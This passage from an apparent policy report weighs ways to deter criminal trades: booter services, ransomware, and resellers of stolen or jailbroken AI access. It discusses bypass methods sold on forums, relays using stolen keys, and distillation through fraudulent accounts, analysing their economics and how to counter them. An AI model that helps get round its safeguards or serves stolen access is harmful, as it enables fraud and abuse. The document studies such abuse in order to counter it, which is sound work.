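Dutch police copied the idea in 2021, and police in five other countries joined them that December. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven of these campaigns with the same kind of honeypot data, covering about 2 million attacks on 12 countries. They compared each country that had a campaign with three or four similar countries that did not.

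| Campaign | Change in attacks relative to comparison countries | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January–April 2021 | 6% more | No |
| Netherlands, August–December 2021 | 30% more | Yes |
| Denmark, from December 2021 | 27% fewer | No |
| Finland, from December 2021 | 14% more | No |
| Norway, from December 2021 | 7% fewer | No |
| Portugal, from December 2021 | 36% fewer | Yes |
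| Sweden, from December 2021 | 3% more | No |

Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The only significant fall, in attacks on Portugal, is the least reliable result, because those attacks had not followed the same trend as attacks on the comparison countries before the campaigns. The researchers also dropped some comparison countries until the earlier trends matched, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the estimates are.

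Each comparison included so few countries that the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit. The Finnish result is compatible with anything from about 40% fewer attacks to more than twice as many. The study could not have detected an effect as small as the one that might have flattened the British trend.

Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the home visits may account for much of the effect in Britain. The messages also differed, as all the British adverts warned about the law, while some of the European ones asked players not to spoil games for others. Norway's campaign ended early because Google's systems flagged the police advert for breaking the company's rules.

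### Direct contact

The National Crime Agency (NCA) has continued its personal visits through a programme called Cyber Prevent, to which police refer people who seem to be drifting into computer crime. The agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) follows 1,041 people referred between December 2017 and April 2025, most of them under 18. By September 2025, six (0.58%) had a new proven offence under Britain's computer misuse law, and 144 (13.8%) had a new proven offence of any kind.

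The agency compares the first figure with a survey estimate that 1.14% of British teenagers persist in computer offences. That estimate falls within the margin of error of the agency's own figure, which runs from 0.3% to 1.3%. The comparison is also uneven because police prove few computer crimes, whereas teenagers can admit to any number of them in a survey. The benchmark for all crime is about 29%, but it describes people who had already been through the justice system, and many of those referred had not. The agency makes no causal claim, and its figures do not support one.

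There are a few examples of people who stopped. A former booter seller told Collier and colleagues about quitting after American police, who were contacting many people at the time, sent a personal email. The seller said such a message is frightening because it proves someone is looking at you, and that many young people would treat it as a second chance.

In 2016, American police privately warned the administrator of Hack Forums that there would be legal consequences if the site kept its section for booter adverts, then its busiest. The administrator closed it. Attacks then fell by about 28% worldwide, with larger drops in Britain (45%) and the United States (38%) and a smaller one in Russia (16%). The effect lasted 13 weeks, according to Collier and colleagues' earlier study. The effects of the large seizures in 2018 and 2022 were shorter. The threat was easy to obey because the administrator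 had a legal business to protect and gave up only one part of it. Few sellers of stolen AI access are in that position, but the administrators of the forums and chat services where they advertise may be.

### Arrests and sentences

Arrests of booter operators usually made no measurable difference to the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five police campaigns between June 2016 and January 2019. The number of attacks did not change significantly after three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests. It fell after the other two, but police also closed the services in both, so the arrests may have added little.

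Publicised sentences had no consistent effect either. Attacks fell after two of four sentencing events, and longer sentences were not followed by larger drops. The drops appeared in Poland, France and Russia instead of the countries where the courts sat, so the researchers think something else caused them, such as large booters closing temporarily.

Their interviews and chat records help explain this. The researchers searched about 1.8 million messages and found no discussion of the sentences. Operators' beliefs about their own risk were mostly accurate. Those outside the United States and Europe thought arrest was unlikely, and smaller ones thought the police would not bother with them. Those who had heard about the court cases assumed that the defendants had made mistakes that they themselves would avoid.

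Research on darknet drug markets is mixed. Isak Ladegaard (2018) found that trade did not fall after publicity about the life sentence given to the founder of Silk Road, the first large darknet market. Jason Chan, Shu He and colleagues (2023) found in *Shedding Light on the Dark* that trade fell after the arrest of a large seller, including outside the country that made the arrest. One possible reason for the difference is that sellers already knew that running a market was dangerous, whereas the arrest of another seller was closer to their own situation.

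International cooperation seems to matter more than any single case. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang studied denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. They compared attacks before and after countries began enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that commits members to similar laws and to helping each other's investigations. Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but had no similar effect in countries that opted out of parts of the cooperation, and some attacks moved elsewhere. The finding fits what booter operators said about borders. However, the data are old, and countries that join a treaty may improve their network security at the same time.

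### Naming people whom police cannot arrest

Governments can publish a suspect's name even when the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them. The best-known case involves LockBit, a group that rented out ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Criminals called affiliates carried out the attacks and shared the ransom with the group.

In February 2024 police from several countries took over LockBit's website. Affiliates who logged in saw their usernames and a message that the police might soon be in touch. In May the British, American and Australian governments named a Russian national as the group's leader and imposed sanctions. American prosecutors published criminal charges, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to an arrest, the same sum the leader had earlier offered to anyone who could identify them.

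The NCA announced at the same time that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. These figures predate the naming, so they measure the effect of the takeover and the messages to affiliates. They are good evidence that LockBit lost partners, but some affiliates rented from rival groups instead. LockBit continued with a much weaker reputation and released a new version of its software in 2025. The person who ran its accounts denied being the Russian the governments had named.

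Sanctions put pressure on ransomware groups that publicity alone would not have. A victim who pays a sanctioned person may break the law, so affiliates have a practical reason to avoid a group whose leader is sanctioned. Evil Corp, a Russian group that stole from bank accounts, had this problem after the United States charged its alleged leader and sanctioned the group in December 2019. It renamed its ransomware several times, and at least one of its members later worked with LockBit. Each time it changed the name, it gave up a known brand, much as Hansa's sellers had to give up their ratings. Microsoft's naming of the alleged Storm-2139 developers came with no such sanctions, and their customers were buying cheap access to AI models, not paying ransoms that banks and insurers check.

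Naming also limits travel, at least for people who want to visit countries that cooperate with the United States. But suspects who have been named know to stay at home, which makes them harder to arrest. American prosecutors charged a Russian seller of stolen card numbers in 2011 and kept the charges secret. Police caught the seller on holiday in the Maldives in 2014, and an American court later imposed a 27-year sentence. If prosecutors had published the name in 2011, the seller might have lost some business but would probably have gone on holiday somewhere else.

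Governments may still prefer to publish charges when an arrest is very unlikely. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in 2014, and none has stood trial. Such officers have a government salary and official protection, so public charges probably harm them less than they would harm a criminal who needs the trust of strangers.

### How naming might work, and how it can go wrong

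Supporters of naming argue that it works mainly through distrust. A named person's partners have to wonder how the police identified that person, whether the police have the partners' messages too, and whether the person will trade information for leniency. This could disrupt a group even if the named person isn't afraid. Naming should work best against businesses whose members share money or secrets, like LockBit or the alleged Storm-2139 network, and worst against a lone seller with an automated shop. The effect is hard to measure because naming usually follows a seizure or an infiltration, which causes distrust by itself.

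Naming can also raise a criminal's status. When a government calls someone one of the world's most harmful hackers, it confirms that their product works. After the press exposed WormGPT's developer, other sellers used the product's name to attract customers. A young offender with no career to protect may enjoy the attention, while someone who hoped for a legitimate job, as that developer did, has more to lose.

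Retaliation is another risk. People in Storm-2139's channels published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the action against Webstresser. Collier and colleagues also warn that arrests and crackdowns can bring a community closer together. They see an advantage in quiet warnings, which don't have this effect.

The most serious objection to naming individuals is that a company may name the wrong person. In its 2011 lawsuit over the Kelihos botnet, Microsoft named the owner of a Czech domain company, then dropped its claims about a month later after reviewing evidence that the owner had not controlled the addresses the botnet used. A civil complaint contains allegations, and when defendants do not appear, nobody tests the evidence in court. A person abroad who is wrongly named must hire an American lawyer or live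 with the accusation. Companies can reduce this risk by waiting for police to confirm the person's identity. Microsoft partly did this when it withheld two American names, though for a different reason.

### Who responds

People respond most when they are new to the activity, have other things to do and live where the police could visit them. The British adverts seem to have affected people who were just starting to look for a booter. Collier told Professional Security, a trade magazine, that the adverts might not work on people who were already involved. Some experienced booter operators did quit after the FBI's 2018 seizures, though. One said that the work was tedious and the added risk made it no longer worth doing, which suggests that it paid too little to keep someone who had become nervous.

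In the trade in AI access, the equivalent groups are students who resell spare credit, customers who do not know that a relay uses stolen keys, and curious people who try a nudify site. Many of them may not realize that what they are doing is illegal or breaks the provider's rules.

Warnings are least likely to work on professional sellers who already know the law, live beyond its reach and have paying customers, such as established relay operators in countries that don't cooperate with American courts. People who run downloaded models at home are also hard to warn, because they don't use a seller's page or provider's account where a message could appear.

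AI companies could test warnings better than police can. A provider could identify accounts that are repeatedly used to seek forbidden output, show a warning to a randomly chosen half of them, and count later attempts in both halves. The test would work less well for people who use a relay, because the provider sees only the relay's account and the warning might never reach the person who typed the request.

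## Payments, hosting and stronger safeguards as alternatives

Professional sellers who ignore warnings still need a way to take payment, a supply of working accounts, somewhere to run their service and a method that gets past the safeguards. Banks, hosting companies and AI providers can take these away without a court order, and often without learning the seller's name. Researchers have measured the effects of banks and platforms doing this in other illegal trades.

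### Cutting off payments

To take credit cards, an online seller needs an account at a bank that belongs to a card network such as Visa. The bank must cover refunds if the seller disappears, so banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller can replace a lost domain in minutes for a few dollars. But according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a seller who loses a bank may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another.

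Researchers studied 40 programmes that sold medicines or counterfeit software, mostly advertised through spam and manipulated search results. The trade depended on very few banks. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they examined. For the new study, the team placed 676 orders over about two years, and card issuers told them which bank had processed each of the 429 that went through.

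From November 2011, some brand owners made their own test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine banks that did not act. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a seller that had stopped using an account.

| Next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
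|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints pushed sellers out of their banks, but the share of orders that failed was almost the same with or without a complaint. The gap was wider among software sellers, where 38% of orders failed after a complaint and 18% failed without one, though the first figure is only six of 16 orders. Some orders failed because sellers had learned to spot undercover buyers, so a failed order doesn't prove that the seller had closed.

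Forum posts are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One large manufacturer had complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened. One programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A forum member soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and most of those sellers found new banks.

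Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could object to sales of that brand. AI companies would face the same problem. If Anthropic complained about a relay, the relay could stop offering Claude and keep selling OpenAI's and Google's models, so the companies would probably need to complain together.

Sellers also screened customers more carefully and lost sales as a result. After one medicine programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised their transactions, and one software seller ran its sales through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.

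### What vDOS earned after PayPal acted

*Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, measures the income of vDOS, a large booter, directly from records leaked after it was hacked. vDOS had earned over $597,000 in two years. Researchers posing as customers identified the PayPal accounts of nearly two dozen booters, and PayPal began closing the accounts and seizing the balances.

KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that vDOS's PayPal income fell by $12,458, or 44%, in August 2015, from a monthly average of $28,523 over the previous five months. Its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, which made up for about half of the loss. The owners then tried other card payment processors, but these usually closed the accounts too. Income through them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 in June 2016.

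Total monthly income fell from over $42,000 at its peak to just over $20,000 in the last full month. Attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Most customers who had paid through PayPal left and did not come back. The fall lasted almost a year, while the 2022 booter seizures reduced attacks for only about six weeks.

The records cover only vDOS, so they don't show whether customers who left bought attacks elsewhere. PayPal was closing rivals' accounts at the same time, which would have made switching harder but not impossible. There was also no comparison group of similar booters that PayPal had left alone.

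An anonymous commenter under the article also objected that vDOS had been losing PayPal accounts for years and that less than half of the money had ever reached its owners. Before August 2015, customers were paying about $28,500 a month through PayPal and $9,000 in Bitcoin. If the owners had kept only half of the PayPal money, their income would have been about $23,000 a month, and a drop to $20,000 in Bitcoin would have been a small loss. Nobody has verified the claim, but payments received are an upper limit on what the owners kept.

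Payment pressure caused lasting disruption but did not deter the two owners. Their costs were so low that nearly all their income was profit, so the business was still worth running on half of it. It ended in September 2016, when the Israeli authorities arrested the owners, both 18.

Relays may be more vulnerable to payment cutoffs than vDOS was. All 20 relays tested in *What the Middleman Delivers* accepted credit cards or PayPal, and many of their customers are ordinary developers who may not want to pay a stranger in cryptocurrency. A relay that pays for its accounts also has higher costs than a booter, so losing half its sales could wipe out its profit. A relay running on stolen keys could survive, as vDOS did. Customers in China could also pay through domestic services, where American companies have less influence.

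Pressure through payment companies also reaches sellers who use open models and so have no provider that could cut them off. Of 188 AI websites that Lin and colleagues examined, 52 used models without safeguards. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, the site would take in about $280,000 a month, which would be hard to collect without banks or payment companies.

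### Accounts bought and disabled

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tested what happens when a platform destroys sellers' stock. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of four cents each. They used patterns in how the sellers had registered the accounts to build a program that found others like them. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, several million in all.

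The researchers immediately bought 14,067 more accounts from the ten sellers with the largest stocks, and 90% of them no longer worked. One seller posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879, and only 54% of those didn't work. Prices hardly changed, so the sellers seem to have had no trouble making new accounts.

The study also suggests that telephone checks might have raised the sellers' costs. Facebook accounts that had passed one were advertised at $0.45 to $1.50, compared with $0.10 for accounts that had not. These are only advertised prices, because the researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, but they suggest that the check made an account at least four times as expensive.

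The cost of an account and the time it survives both affect a reseller's profit:

profit per account = daily income × days until the ban − cost of the account

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account costs a reseller $1 and earns $2 a day for 30 days, for a profit of $59. If the provider bans the account after 15 days, the reseller still makes $29. If an identity check raises the cost to $40 but the account still lasts 30 days, the profit is $20. If the provider does both, the reseller loses $10 on every account. Faster bans and higher account costs may therefore have little effect unless they are combined.

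### What Anthropic's bans show

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, later edition of the same page) and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it reached 11.4 million, almost eight times as many (Anthropic, July 2026).

Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts belonged to resellers. The increase could come from more fraud, better detection or more customers. The 2025 editions describe bans for breaking the usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention the rules on supported regions, so the company may now be counting more kinds of ban.

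Even an exact count of banned reseller accounts would be a poor measure of success. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial resale networks that replace each banned account with a new one, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If every account had been banned and replaced weekly, that network would have accounted for about 520,000 bans in six months while still serving its customers.

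Anthropic found the networks while investigating distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. It alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In response, it tightened verification in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. By April 2026 it was also asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Business Today (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said this applied only to a small number of cases that looked like fraud or abuse.

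The trade has continued. In July The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies were using Claude through various workarounds that Anthropic was about to block. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) covers Anthropic's September allegation that Chinese AI companies had passed their own customers' requests to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Later that month Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reported more than 10,800 relay servers that hid users' identities, though the headline figure is 80,000. There is no earlier count to show whether the number was rising or falling.

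Low relay prices also suggest that accounts were still easy to get. In a June 2026 article, Lenhard compared prices at 49 relays, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98% from official prices. But some relays may charge so little because they supply worse models than they advertise.

Bans also hurt innocent customers. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 of Anthropic's bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or about 0.4% of all bans. Thomas and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 0.006% for Twitter's action, though Twitter targeted only accounts made by a few known sellers. Neither figure counts wrongly banned customers who never appealed.

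### Stolen logins and spending limits

A thief who takes over a customer's account does not need to pass an identity check, because the customer already has. The identity-security company Okta examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. It found 24 API keys that still worked with four AI services. It also found session tokens, which keep a browser logged in, for many others. A thief with a valid token may be able to use the account without a password.

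Of the 561 tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 (29%) had not expired by the day of the release, compared with 94% of Google's tokens, which cover email and other services as well as AI. Anthropic's tokens probably expire sooner, which would leave a reseller less time to use or sell them. Companies can also cancel tokens early, so some of the unexpired tokens may no longer have worked.

Customers can limit their losses by setting a maximum spend on each key. Okta mentions a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill. A thief who resold that much access at a tenth of the official price would earn $2,500. With a $200 limit on the key, the thief would earn $20, which might not be worth the effort of finding the key. Such limits could reduce theft by lowering what a thief can gain, without deterring anyone in the legal sense.

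Customers can also restrict a key to known internet addresses, and browser makers are introducing login sessions that work only on the original device. Okta sells protection against stolen logins, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat, but these measures do not depend on its products. None of these measures would stop a reseller who opens accounts with false details, so providers also need account checks.

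### Pressure on hosts and platforms

A relay's server may stay online after a court seizes its domain, so some enforcers go to the hosting company. This works when the host has a legitimate business to protect. Many of the companies that served Kiwi Farms dropped it, but its owner eventually found ways to keep it online. Lumma's operators moved towards Russian hosts.

Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints. In October 2026 American authorities seized the website of one, virtualine.net, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). The department says the company boasted on Hack Forums that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". The company also offered a plan for customers the police had asked about, which would move their servers to a shell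 company with no apparent connection to the host.

The case was about sexual images and money laundering, not AI access, but it shows the limits of seizing a host's website. The company had used five other names. According to the department, it was still hosting a site that sold illegal images when the seizure was announced. Losing the domain made it harder for new customers to find the host but did not turn off existing customers' servers, so a seller of bypass tools on such a host might have been unaffected.

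Code and model libraries are easier to influence because they want to keep their legitimate users. Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face removes models without safeguards only when a user reports them. The site could search for them automatically, as the researchers did. But automatic removal would affect many people with legitimate uses, and a single library could not remove copies that have already spread to other libraries.

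Chat services and forums can remove a seller's advertisements and subscriber list together. Hack Forums did this to booters in 2016, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. AI resellers advertise on Telegram and Discord, but nobody has published a similar measurement of what happens when those services close resellers' channels.

### Safeguards and the price of a bypass

A seller whose method stops working has to find another or refund customers. Hughes and colleagues studied forums where, after late 2024, methods for bypassing commercial models' safeguards usually lasted a few days to a week.

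Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers will pay $30 for a month of reliable access. If each method lasts five days and the seller needs one day to find the next, the service works 83% of the time and is worth about $25 a month. If the search takes ten days, the service works a third of the time and is worth about $10. Providers can therefore lower the seller's income by fixing methods faster or by making new ones harder to find. Making them harder to find also raises the seller's costs, because each method takes more time.

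Prices might still rise if many sellers quit and the product became scarce, as one would expect with cheats for well-defended games. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to know the price per day of working access, which advertisements for monthly subscriptions don't show.

The main limit on this approach is that anyone can download an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has already removed. In late 2026 the best open models were some months behind the best closed ones. A closed provider's safeguards can make the newest capabilities harder to misuse, but they cannot prevent misuse for tasks that open models can already do, such as writing fraudulent emails or sexual stories.

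That delay may still be valuable. For example, if a new closed model is good at finding security flaws, software companies could use it to fix some of them before an open model catches up. The delay matters less to buyers who cannot run a good open model themselves, which usually takes expensive hardware. They can, however, pay someone else to run one.

Account controls may affect how long the delay lasts. Anthropic argues that companies use distillation to copy its models' abilities without the safeguards, and that releasing the copies openly would spread those abilities beyond anyone's control. If so, resellers help make the open models that later compete with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because the companies it accused are its competitors. The count of 16 million exchanges also does not measure how much the copying improved their models.

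Open models also limit what bypass sellers can charge. A customer should pay no more for a bypass than the closed model's extra quality is worth to them, so prices should fall as open models catch up. Sellers could then leave because free models had taken their customers, even if enforcement had deterred no one.

A commercial provider with weak safeguards can have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues describe the early 2026 controversy over the image generator in xAI's Grok, which people used to make sexual and violent images of real people without their consent. The generator was promoted as having few restrictions on sexual content. Customers who could get such images there had no reason to pay a seller like the alleged members of Storm-2139.

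### Comparing the measures

The ratings in this table are our judgement, based on the evidence from all the trades discussed so far. Few of the studies concern AI access.

| Measure | Cost to the seller | How quickly sellers recover | Strength of evidence | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suits | Small if the seller is abroad and ignores them | Weeks, often with fewer customers | Weak, mostly plaintiffs' figures | Wrong accusations and possible risks for researchers |
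| Domain seizures | Lost visitors | Often within a day or two; booter attacks recovered in about six weeks | Strong for booters | Small, if the list of domains is accurate |
| Public naming | Lost partners, travel and legal work | The named person may quit, but others can take over | Weak, a few cases | Severe for anyone wrongly named |
| Payment pressure | Lost balances and customers who want to pay by card | Weeks to find a bank; vDOS had not recovered after a year | Moderate, without comparison groups | Honest sellers may lose accounts |
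| Account controls | Lost stock and dearer replacements | Partly within two weeks | Moderate, one good field test | Mistaken bans and loss of privacy |
| Safeguards | Repeated work and unhappy customers | Days, until the next method | Weak to moderate, mostly forum posts | Refusals of legitimate requests |

Against sellers of access to commercial models, payment pressure and account controls look like better value than lawsuits, because they target things that cost more to replace than a web address. But they need constant work. The software manufacturer succeeded by complaining about each new bank account, and Twitter's sellers began to recover within two weeks of a single large purge.

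Lawsuits can make the other measures more effective. The records a plaintiff collects early in the case might reveal payment accounts or a group of linked customer accounts. A company could then ask to have them all closed on the day the seller's domain is seized, so that a seller who returns with a new domain has no way to take payment or supply the product.

### The risk to safety researchers

People who test AI safeguards often try to bypass them to find weaknesses. They may then publish the method or software so that others can check the result. If a court accepted Microsoft's theory that software for evading its filters breaks the copyright rule on digital locks, a company might use the same theory against such a researcher. The company would not have to show that the researcher had broken into anything.

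Microsoft's lawsuit concerned stolen keys and thousands of harmful images, which is very different from research. But a researcher with little money might still avoid useful work because of a small risk of an expensive lawsuit. A default judgment could add to the uncertainty, since the judge might accept Microsoft's legal theory without hearing anyone argue against it.

The American rule exempts some good-faith security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them.

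That reasoning suggests that account bans are the more immediate threat. A researcher who repeatedly asks for forbidden output can look just like a customer of a bypass seller, and a ban ends the work without any lawsuit. In 2024 a group of AI researchers therefore proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for doing good-faith research and responsibly reporting what they find.

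It is hard to decide who qualifies as a researcher. Anthropic says fraudsters often exploited its programme for security researchers, so a promise to leave researchers alone would also attract resellers posing as researchers. Independent reviewers could check applicants, but this would take time and might exclude people without the backing of a university or company.

Companies could reduce the legal risk more simply by limiting their copyright claims to people who sell access or use stolen credentials. Microsoft could still have brought its claims against the alleged suppliers of Storm-2139, and a researcher who used their own account and published the results for free would face little legal risk.
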